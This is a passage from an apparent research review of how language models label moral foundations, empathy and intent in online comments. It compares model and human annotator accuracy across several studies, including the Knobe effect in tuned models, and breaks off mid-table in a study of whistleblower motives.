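But Bulla and colleagues had removed many of the hard cases first. They dropped all the comments on French politics because the annotators agreed so little about them. They also dropped labels from annotators who were unsure, comments with only one label, and comments that some annotators had called non-moral and others had given a foundation. That left 5,594 comments, less than a third of the corpus. The choice of rule matters mostly for the comments they removed. Their results suggest that GPT-4 labels comments well when people mostly agree, but are much weaker evidence of how well it labels the others.

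They also offer a possible explanation for the model's success. The reference label is roughly an average of several people's judgments, and a model trained on the writing of a huge number of people may come closer to that average than any one person does. If so, a model can beat most individual annotators without understanding morality better than they do.

The fairness results also support the idea that the reference rule caused most of the conflict between the two papers. When scored against majority labels, GPT-4 missed only 12% of the fairness comments with the single prompt and 22% with the two-step prompt, but most of the comments it flagged as fairness were false positives. Claude shows the same pattern in *Beyond Human Judgment*, although the two papers used different models, prompts and methods.

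Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the model on most of them. The paper doesn't report how many posts were reviewed. Because the model had found more in all of them, the check couldn't identify posts where it had missed moral content that people had found.

The published examples are mixed. In one, a commenter condemns a therapist for telling a friend something confidential, calling this "immoral and extremely disrespectful". No annotator marked a foundation, but Claude marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The comment surely makes a moral judgment, but five foundations are hard to defend. Some annotators may have noticed the judgment but chosen "thin" morality instead of a foundation, an option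 that Claude's prompt didn't offer.

In another example, a commenter tells a poster to call the police about a stolen cat. Claude marked authority because the comment appeals to the police. But the commenter seems to want the cat back, and someone can want that without believing that people should defer to authority.

The rankings themselves are also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The published percentiles for Reddit fit a league table of seven, made up of six people and one model:

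| Model | Rank on fairness | Rank on "any moral content" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2nd of 7 | 4th of 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5th of 7 | 7th of 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5th of 7 | 7th of 7 |

All three models came first or second on care, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They did much worse at telling whether a comment had any moral content, which can be explained by false positives adding up across the five foundations. If these errors were independent, Claude would wrongly report at least one foundation in 63% of the comments that have none, compared with 26% for the average annotator. Mistakes on the same comment tend to overlap, so the real figures are probably lower, but the gap would remain.

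The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on a separate collection of news texts labelled by crowdworkers. It ranked near the middle of the human annotators for authority, loyalty and sanctity, while the other three models were mostly in the top quarter.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 comments

Even if every error rate in *Beyond Human Judgment* is correct, a model can rank high and still be wrong about most of the comments it flags. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 comments express fairness. Claude misses 12.3% of them and wrongly flags 27.2% of the other 900. The average annotator misses 40.9% and wrongly flags 9.4%. The last row shows the result if three such annotators worked independently and the majority decided.

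| Labeller | Comments flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 333 | 88 | 245 | 12 | 26% |
| One average annotator | 144 | 59 | 85 | 41 | 41% |
| Majority of three | 86 | 64 | 22 | 36 | 74% |

Claude makes 257 mistakes in 1,000 comments, and the average annotator makes 126. Claude still ranks higher because Skorski and Landowska rank labellers by balanced accuracy, which gives the 100 comments about fairness as much weight as the other 900. On that measure, Claude scores 80% and the average annotator 75%. Claude would make fewer mistakes than the average annotator only if more than about 38% of the comments expressed fairness.

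Which labeller is better depends on what the labels are for. Claude suits a researcher who wants to collect comments about fairness and has people to check the flagged ones, because they could find 88 of the 100 by reading a third of the material. But a researcher who counted Claude's flags without correcting for its known error rates would report that 33% of the comments mention fairness, when the true figure is 10%. The single annotator's count of 14% would be much closer, partly because misses and false alarms cancel out.

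Claude should do much better at labelling harm on r/AmItheAsshole. In Trager and colleagues' counts, at least half the annotators marked care in 343 of the forum's 1,339 comments (26%), about twice the share in the whole corpus. If Claude's error rates for care also hold there, it would make about 126 mistakes per 1,000 comments, compared with 149 for the average annotator, and 69% of its flags would be right. The same model can therefore label harm well on this forum but label fairness poorly in a collection where few people mention it.

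### Small classifiers trained on the labels

Researchers can fine-tune a small language model instead of prompting a large one. They train the small model further on comments that people have already labelled. They usually choose BERT or one of its successors, which can be trained to score a text instead of writing a reply.

In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska trained one of these successors, DeBERTa, on four-fifths of the Reddit comments and tested it on the rest. They also trained a version on tweets and tested it on Reddit. The F1 scores, with Claude given the simple prompt, were:

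| Foundation | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on tweets | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

DeBERTa did better on every foundation when it had trained on Reddit comments. But most of its lead disappeared when it had trained on tweets, and on care and loyalty it was then about level with Claude. (F1 is the safer comparison here. The paper gives DeBERTa a false negative rate of 16% for care but a recall of 72%, which implies 28%, so the two figures probably come from different cut-offs.)

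Part of the classifier's advantage may come from learning the labeling rule rather than from understanding morality. The training labels mark a feature as present if any annotator marked it, so a classifier trained on them learns how often to expect a positive label. Claude didn't have that information and had to guess how strong a hint of fairness should count. The any-annotator rule counts weaker hints than most people would expect.

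Results from 2024 fit this explanation. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 could identify the moral concerns expressed in 2,983 social media posts. GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of only 0.22, against 0.48 for a fine-tuned BERT, and its odds of calling a post moral were more than ten times those of the human annotators. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same examples as BERT raised its score to 0.53. The model must already have been able to recognise much of the moral language, but it needed examples to learn what the annotators would count as moral. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 also scored lower than a fine-tuned BERT on the Reddit corpus, with an F1 of 0.53 for care and 0.19 for purity.

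Fine-tuned classifiers also lose accuracy on texts from a different source than their training data. Trager and colleagues used the majority's labels and found that BERT's F1 for care on Reddit comments was 0.62 after training on Reddit, but 0.43 after training on tweets. Two small prompted models, with 8 billion parameters each, scored about the same as the tweet-trained BERT, reaching at most 0.44 even with five worked examples in the prompt.

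A more recent classifier, CHARM, keeps more of its accuracy on unfamiliar texts. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. They used 30% of the training data available from three large collections, plus a smaller set of tweets with richer labels. For the tweets in this smaller set, CHARM also learned which words annotators had highlighted as evidence and whether the tweet was hate speech. It received scores from a word list for seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours.

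On Reddit comments, CHARM reached an F1 of 0.72. Mformer, a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the same three large collections as CHARM, scored 0.66, and MoVa, a method of prompting a commercial model, scored 0.48. CHARM also beat Mformer on all five collections that neither was trained on, but prompted models beat CHARM on three of those five. The largest gap was on short scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each, where a prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.79 and CHARM scored 0.67. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on opinionated posts and news prepares a classifier less well for abstract statements about right and wrong.

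These results favour fine-tuning when a researcher has several thousand labelled comments from the forum they want to study. Fine-tuning also makes labelling millions of comments much cheaper, because the researcher can run the classifier on their own computer. Without such labels, a prompted model is often as good as a classifier trained on another website's comments, and it can label features that no existing labelled dataset covers, such as intent.

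Most of the prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of items in a related test, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. But the task in that test was to make moral judgments, and a model that judges conduct as most people do could still misreport what a commenter said about it.

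Models can also be good at one foundation and poor at another. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five models scored moral foundations in 40 cases, and two of the researchers scored the same cases without seeing the models' answers. On purity, agreement with the human average, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.05 for OpenAI's o4-mini, slightly worse than chance, to 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on equality, o4-mini had the highest kappa of the five, at 0.64. Forty cases are too few to rank the models with confidence, but a researcher who had tested o4-mini only on equality would not have known that it might fail on purity.

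## How well models rate empathy

Empathy is harder to record than a moral foundation because it comes in degrees and is directed at a particular person. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well models rate empathy in conversations where one person describes a problem and another tries to help. These conversations are much kinder than those on r/AmItheAsshole, but the researchers were unusually careful about what counts as a good rating.

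### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections. Each collection has its own framework, meaning a fixed set of questions and a rating scale.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowdworkers, one of whom describes an emotional situation | 3 | 1–5 |
| EPITOME | Posts from Reddit's mental health forums, each with one reply | 3 | 0–2 |
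| Perceived Empathy | Personal stories that people recorded, each with one written reply | 9 | 1–7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which a person supports an AI that plays someone with trouble at work | 6 | 1–5 |

EPITOME measures whether the person replying expresses warmth ("Emotional Reactions"), tries to find out more about the other person's feelings ("Explorations") and communicates an understanding of them ("Interpretations"). Lend an Ear also covers bad habits, such as giving unsolicited advice.

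Three of the co-authors served as the experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The three experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each gave 1,050 ratings. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, supplied another 2,844.

To measure agreement, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss more leniently than a wide one:

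weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The squared gap between ratings of 4 and 5 is 1, and between ratings of 1 and 5 it is 16. If the average squared gap is 0.6, and pairing the same ratings at random would give an average of 1.5, the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/1.5 = 0.6.

The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. These are some of the questions on which the experts agreed most and least:

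| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing Emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating Understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating Emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
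| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

(The first column gives the middle value of the three expert pairs.)

Gemini scored higher than the experts on Interpretations because of how the scores were calculated, not because it understood replies better. Agreement was 0.62 between the second and third experts, but below 0.30 between each of them and the first. The researchers compared Gemini with the middle of the three expert ratings, which is the shared rating whenever two experts agree. One expert's unusual ratings therefore lowered the experts' score more than Gemini's.

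Gemini also received more guidance than the human raters. Its prompt contained several pages of advice on supportive conversation, such as acknowledging feelings before suggesting solutions, and three examples with expert scores, while the experts received only a brief overview. This guidance may explain some of the gap between Gemini and the crowdworkers, though the crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME replies had up to an hour of training and still reached only 0.51 on Explorations.

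The other models did somewhat worse. When all three models were given scored examples, their median agreement with the experts was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. These figures come from the paper's supplement, which differs slightly from the main text on Gemini. "Near-expert" is a fair description of Gemini and Claude but generous for GPT-4o.

### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

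Kumar and colleagues' main claim is that models are reliable on roughly the same questions as experts. Across the 21 questions, agreement between experts correlated at 0.67 with agreement between Gemini and the experts. For the crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17. Agreement between experts was 0.58 or higher on ten questions, and Gemini's agreement with the experts reached that level on nine of them. But it also reached that level on six of the other eleven, so a model can sometimes do well even when experts agree less with each other.

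High agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that a model will do well. The clearest failure is on Dismissing Emotions, where the experts agreed moderately with each other but the models hardly agreed with them. In the supplement, no model scored above 0.14 on it with either of two kinds of prompt. One supporter in the Lend an Ear chats answered a troubled partner with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others took it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

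The researchers attribute the differences between questions to what a rater can see. In one EPITOME reply, for example, someone asks a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" A rater looking for Explorations can point to that question and then only has to grade it. All three experts rated it weak, partly because it sends the person elsewhere for support.

Interpretations often require more guesswork. In another EPITOME conversation, someone writes that they feel nothing after their grandfather's death. The person replying says that the same thing happened to them, that it made them feel less human, and that they eventually felt the loss. The person replying may be showing that they understand or just talking about themselves. To decide, a rater has to imagine what that person meant and how the reply would feel to someone in the first writer's position.

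This explanation fits many of the results but not all. One question is about how much effort the person put into a reply. Nobody can see effort, yet the experts agreed at 0.66 and Gemini agreed with them at 0.70, probably because length and detail influenced them all. Demonstrating Understanding is specifically about paraphrasing, which is visible, but the experts agreed at only 0.43. Agreement may depend less on whether a quality is visible than on whether raters rely on the same clue to it.

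Even a perfect rating of the text wouldn't show what the writer felt. In a later experiment with 968 people, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, found that people's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. A model scored the conversations on all six Lend an Ear behaviours, and its scores for dismissing emotions are less trustworthy than the others. But independent human raters compared pairs of conversations, and their preferences supported the scores overall.

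People can also express empathy in writing and still have a low empathy score. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) describes a participant who read a news story about people being killed and wrote "my heart just breaks", but had the lowest possible score. The paper treats the score as a labelling error, and two models gave labels that fitted the text better. It might be an error, but people can also write what they think a decent person would say. An empathy field should therefore record what a comment expresses, not what the commenter feels.

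### Expert agreement as a yardstick

Kumar and colleagues argue that no single rating of empathy is correct, because competent experts can reasonably disagree. They ask how well experts agree with each other and whether a model agrees with experts about as well, rather than only scoring the model against a reference label, as in the tests on moral foundations. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." If experts can't agree on a question, the question may need rewriting before researchers conclude that the model is at fault.

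Their comparison with F1 shows why this is useful. When they treated the median expert rating as correct, the experts had an average F1 of 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME but only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, even though their kappas were higher there. Perceived Empathy has seven possible ratings to EPITOME's three, so exact matches are rarer, and F1 penalizes a rating of 5 instead of 6 as much as a rating of 1 instead of 7.

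But agreement among experts can't reveal a mistake they all share. Perceived Empathy provides a rare way to check for one, because the people who told their stories also rated the replies. Six of the questions are about whether a reply would make that person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The experts agreed with one another at 0.55 to 0.65 on these questions, but their median agreement with the people who received the replies was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

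The weighted kappa of 0.11 doesn't prove that the experts systematically misjudged empathy, although the recipients presumably know best whether they felt understood. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness raised both the recipients' and the crowdworkers' ratings. The recipients mostly gave 5, 6 or 7, and the crowdworkers' averages were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa also falls when one group rates everything higher, even if both groups rank the replies the same way. If the experts did misjudge empathy, a model that copied them would repeat their errors.

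Shared training can also lead annotators to agree with one another more than with outsiders. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) reports that the crowdworkers who first labelled the EPITOME collection agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.69. Their labels matched those of Kumar and colleagues' experts at only 0.37 on Interpretations.

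Experts with different approaches may hardly agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to people seeking mental health support. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to different views of what a good response is, not to carelessness. If Kumar and colleagues had recruited experts from several schools of thought, those experts might have agreed much less with each other, and the same model might have seemed to exceed their level of agreement.

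### Newer models

Tests of newer models on related tasks give mixed results. In *ESC-Skills* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated replies in 100 emotional-support conversations. Its agreement with human ratings of overall quality was 0.65 on weighted kappa, while the three human raters' agreement with one another was 0.54 on Fleiss's kappa. Unlike weighted kappa, Fleiss's kappa normally gives no credit for near misses, so the model's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it did better than the human raters.

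A model can also rank replies well but score them too high. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a model judge gave GPT-5.2's replies to therapy clients an overall score of 6.65, while eleven mental health professionals gave them 5.30. Both the model and the professionals ranked GPT-5.2's replies above those of the original human therapists. A researcher could perhaps use such a judge to compare two groups of comments, but not to estimate what share of comments are empathetic.

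Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, found much less agreement. They had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 3,000 chatbot messages on several qualities, including empathy. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.24 for the empathy ratings, compared with a median of 0.60 for the three older models in Kumar and colleagues' study.

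The instructions probably explain some of the difference. The Keemans told the models to give no more than 3 out of 5 for "performative validation", so each model had to distinguish hollow warmth from real understanding, a kind of judgment on which people also disagree. The Keemans' company was also releasing its own judge model, which gave them an interest in finding fault with the others.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check replies to Reddit posts for ten specific tactics, instead of giving each reply an overall empathy score. This should make disagreements easier to trace, because a rater can check whether a reply contains a given tactic.

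### From supportive replies to hostile comments

On r/AmItheAsshole, a commenter can condemn the poster, comfort the poster's wife and mock her mother in the same paragraph. Kumar and colleagues' questions are meant for conversations in which a supporter speaks to the person who needs support, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model would tell apart a commenter's attitudes toward different people.

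Hou and colleagues adapted their two questions about empathy for the poster from EPITOME. The graduate students who tried them out on 40 comments agreed at a kappa of 0.56 on warmth and 0.46 on understanding. After revising the prompt, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label the comments and checked 200 of its answers against their own:

| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the poster | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
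| Understanding of the poster | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The model missed about a third of the warm comments but very few of those that showed understanding, which is surprising because people find understanding hard to judge. Hou and colleagues made the task easier by merging weak and strong understanding into a single "yes". Understanding may also be common in these comments. If 80% of them showed it, a labeller that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.89.

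The best evidence on openly hostile comments comes from Facebook. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (AlDahoul, Tarar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort comments on news of other people's misfortunes into pleasure at the misfortune, hostility without pleasure, sympathy, neutral and unclear. Three models with downloadable weights, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, labelled each comment, and the study used the majority label. On 200 comments that three people had also labelled, the majority vote was 96% accurate and had an F1 of 0.96 for sympathy. Combining the models helped considerably, since each alone was only 84% to 87.5% accurate.

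The prompt included instructions to watch for sarcasm and count sarcastic sympathy as pleasure. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often the models recognised sarcasm, but it suggests that they can usually distinguish sympathy from hostility when the categories are broad and the instructions cover difficult cases.

Broad categories also don't show who receives the sympathy. One of the researchers' examples of a sympathetic comment, under a story about a public figure convicted of fraud, is "I feel for his family, they didn't ask for any of this". The label is correct, but it doesn't mean the commenter felt sorry for the fraudster. The comment about the guitar raises a similar problem because it sympathises with both brothers but blames one. A labeller would need a separate empathy field for each person.

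A model that recognises open hostility may still miss a polite comment that dismisses someone's feelings. "Everyone's family is difficult" contains no insult, but it could be as dismissive as the reply in the Lend an Ear chat. Of Kumar and colleagues' 21 questions, Dismissing Emotions is probably the most relevant to an argumentative forum, and Gemini agreed with the experts least on that question.

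## How models rate intent and motive

People who argue about blame usually argue about intent too. A commenter who thinks a man sold a guitar to hurt his brother will judge him more harshly than one who thinks he was desperate for money. But people's judgments of intent also depend on whether the result was good or bad, so it is hard to say which intent label is correct.

### The chairman who didn't care

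In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment.

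Among people who read the "harm" version of the story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of a separate group, who read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", said that he helped it intentionally. His goal and his professed indifference are the same in both versions.

This tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one is known as the Knobe effect. Knobe found it again in a story about a lieutenant who knowingly sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across the two stories, people's ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful.

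The Knobe effect is usually easy to reproduce. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) found that in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. But the effect may not be universal. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a study of 416 Iranian university students, found no such asymmetry in any of its scenarios, though only 26 students read each one.

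### Six models before and after tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested six models for the Knobe effect using 80 scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10.

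The researchers tested two versions of each model. The pretrained version had only learned to predict text. The other had also gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version rated every scenario 283 times, with some randomness in its answers. The gap is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones:

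| | Gap before tuning | Gap after tuning | Harmful, after tuning | Helpful, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |

People who rated some of the same scenarios gave 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a gap of 3.15.

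Tuning widened the gap in all six models. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the same stage of training causes models' preference for inaction. A wider gap amplifies a human bias only if it is larger than the human gap, and this was true of two models. Gemma 2 9B exceeded the human gap by 0.68 points and Gemma 2 27B by 2.92. The other four tuned models showed a smaller effect than people, although Raimondi and colleagues present their results as consistent with evidence that models often amplify human biases.

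The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from 22 people who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, who wrote the scenarios, used a larger sample in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015). They had 283 people rate 15 of the pairs and found a gap of about 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 8, or about 2 points on the models' scale. Compared with that gap, Gemma 2 2B also amplifies the effect, but Mistral and the two Llama models still don't. The amplification therefore seems specific to the Gemma family, at least among these small models from 2023 and 2024.

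A model can have a small gap and still rate intent differently from people. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B has about half the human gap, mainly because it rated the intent behind helpful side effects at 6.55, two points higher than people did. If it rated real conduct the same way, it would credit people with good intentions they didn't have.

Gemma 2 27B erred mostly at the high end of the scale. Its average of 9.83 for harmful side effects means it must have given the maximum, or close to it, nearly every time. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, and the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less than people's.

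### Removing the gap from inside the model

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to remove the effect from the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each layer of a language model passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran a scenario through both versions of a model, replaced the tuned version's activations at one layer with those of the pretrained version, and then let the tuned version finish the calculation. They repeated this for each layer in turn.

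At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that tuning creates the Knobe effect, that the effect is located in particular middle-to-late layers, and that this replacement can remove it without retraining.

The results support the first conclusion better than the second. A layer's activations contain the results of all the layers before it, so replacing them discards whatever tuning changed up to that point. The patched model is roughly a pretrained model with tuned later layers, which makes it hard to tell which layers were responsible.

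Patching may also have made the tuned models worse at judging intent. Before tuning, all six models gave average ratings between about 3.5 and 5.6, whether the side effect was harmful or helpful. They might have been impartial, or they might have barely been able to interpret the question. In the second case, importing their activations would remove the gap by making the tuned model worse at this too. A good check would be whether a patched model still rates a planned killing as more intentional than an accident.

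The researchers tested the patched models on four general benchmarks, where average scores fell by 1.5 percentage points or less. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, but higher scores on other benchmarks offset most of that drop in its average.

### Whether the Knobe effect is a mistake

Removing the gap is an improvement only if the gap is an error, and philosophers have disagreed about that for two decades. The argument that it is an error is that the chairman wanted profit in both stories, so if he didn't help the environment intentionally, he didn't harm it intentionally either. For this reason, *The Dual Process model*, a psychological study of the effect, treats the usual answer about harm as an illogical intuition.

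One explanation for such an error is that people want to blame the chairman and exaggerate his intent to justify blaming him. Ngo and colleagues found some support for this. People rated a harmful side effect as more intentional when they had a more negative emotional reaction to it. Emotion didn't predict their ratings of helpful side effects, which were lower when people thought the behaviour was rare.

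But anger and blame can't be the whole explanation. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Cova describes a version in which the programme raises overall profits but decreases sales in New Jersey. Most people said the chairperson decreased those sales intentionally, but when the programme increased them, most said the increase was not intentional. People didn't blame the chairperson for the decrease any more than they praised the increase. Cova also points out that the Knobe effect appears in people whose brain damage has dulled their emotional reactions.

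Knobe himself argues that the effect is part of the ordinary concept of intention, which people use to decide who deserves praise or blame. Someone who knowingly causes harm can deserve blame without having aimed at it, but someone who does good usually deserves praise only if they meant to do it. It would then make sense for people to require less before calling an act intentional when its result is bad.

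People don't judge every foreseen harm to be intentional, contrary to Knobe's original version of this theory. In one story, a woman fills in an empty pond to prevent a mosquito infestation. She knows that this will sadden the children who play there, and she deeply regrets it. Most people said that she didn't make the children sad intentionally. Knobe's later account includes the person's attitude as well as foresight.

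The original effect might even come from people's reasonable conclusions about the chairman's attitude, without any influence from moral judgment. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychology of blame, points out that "I don't care" implies different things in the two stories. People expect others to avoid causing harm, so indifference to harm suggests that the chairman is fairly comfortable with it, while indifference to a benefit doesn't suggest that he welcomes it. When experimenters made the harming chairman more reluctant and the helping one more enthusiastic, people rated the two side effects as equally intentional.

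Critics also object to the yes-or-no question. When people could choose the best description of the harm, 86% said the chairman had caused it "knowingly" and 1% said "intentionally". Cova replies that the multiple-choice question is a poor test. He changed the story so that the chairman harms the environment as a means to his goal, which most philosophers would call intentional, and people still rarely chose "intentionally".

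Another possibility is that people say "intentionally" only because they don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, gave 54 people a chance to condemn him first, by agreeing that he knowingly harmed the environment and deserved blame. They still tended to agree that he had harmed it intentionally, and nobody who accepted the first statement rejected the second.

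In another of their experiments, half of 50 people agreed both that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and that he did not do so intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame. To explain this apparent contradiction, Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have a narrow sense, which requires wanting or aiming at the result, and a wide sense, which requires only knowing about it and being to blame.

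The debate is still open. People are also more willing to say that the chairman knew about the harm than that he knew about the help, and *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges the view that this asymmetry is an error. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any single explanation fits everyone, since some people don't show the effect and its strength varies between groups. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect may be an artefact of hypothetical stories, and if so, it would matter less in comments about real conflicts.

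Whether the Knobe effect is an error or part of the ordinary concept of intentional action makes little difference for Gemma 2 27B, because the model shows a larger effect than people do. The question matters more for a patched model that doesn't show the effect, since that model either avoids a human error or uses an ordinary word incorrectly.

Whether models should judge intent as people do also depends on what the ratings are for. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people, so that bad outcomes don't distort their judgments of intent, because the law often ties guilt to intent. That is sensible for a model that helps decide who is responsible, but a researcher who wants to know what commenters think needs labels that preserve the effect of bad outcomes on the commenters' judgments, even if those judgments are mistaken.

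Researchers can avoid much of the trouble by replacing the single intent field with separate fields for whether the person foresaw the harm, aimed at it or regretted it. For the comment about the guitar, "foresaw the harm" would be "yes" and "aimed at the harm" would be "not stated". Two labellers could agree on both answers even if they disagreed about whether the poster hurt his brother intentionally.

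### A whistleblower's motives

A person can act deliberately for good or bad reasons, so motive needs its own field. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares how people and models explain the same deliberate act. In its story, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and, for reasons the story doesn't give, either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

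Each rater read one version and used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate Dr Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and kindness, and on four kinds of motive:

- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- a wish to help others
- self-interest
- hostility, such as wanting to harm or humiliate others

The human ratings came from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people. The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each produced 200 sets of ratings for every version of the story, answering as an ordinary member of the German public whose age and gender varied.

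Like people, the models generally rated a doctor who reported the fraud more favourably than one who kept quiet. In the comparison with the smaller sample, the correlation between human and model ratings of character was at least 0.90 for every model. But each correlation was calculated from only four averages, one for each thing Dr Bauer might do. Llama's correlation was above 0.9 even though it gave almost the same character rating to the silent doctor (4.09) and the doctor who went to the newspaper (4.08), whereas people rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

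The models' ratings of motive matched people's much less well. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as having no more desire to help others than one who stayed silent, with a difference of −0.01 points. Every model rated the reporting doctor's desire to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Reporting raised people's ratings of hostility by 0.66 points, while the change in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49.

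The differences are easiest to see when Dr Bauer goes to the newspaper (the human ratings are from the smaller sample):

| | Good character | Duty | Wish to help | Self-interest | Hostility |
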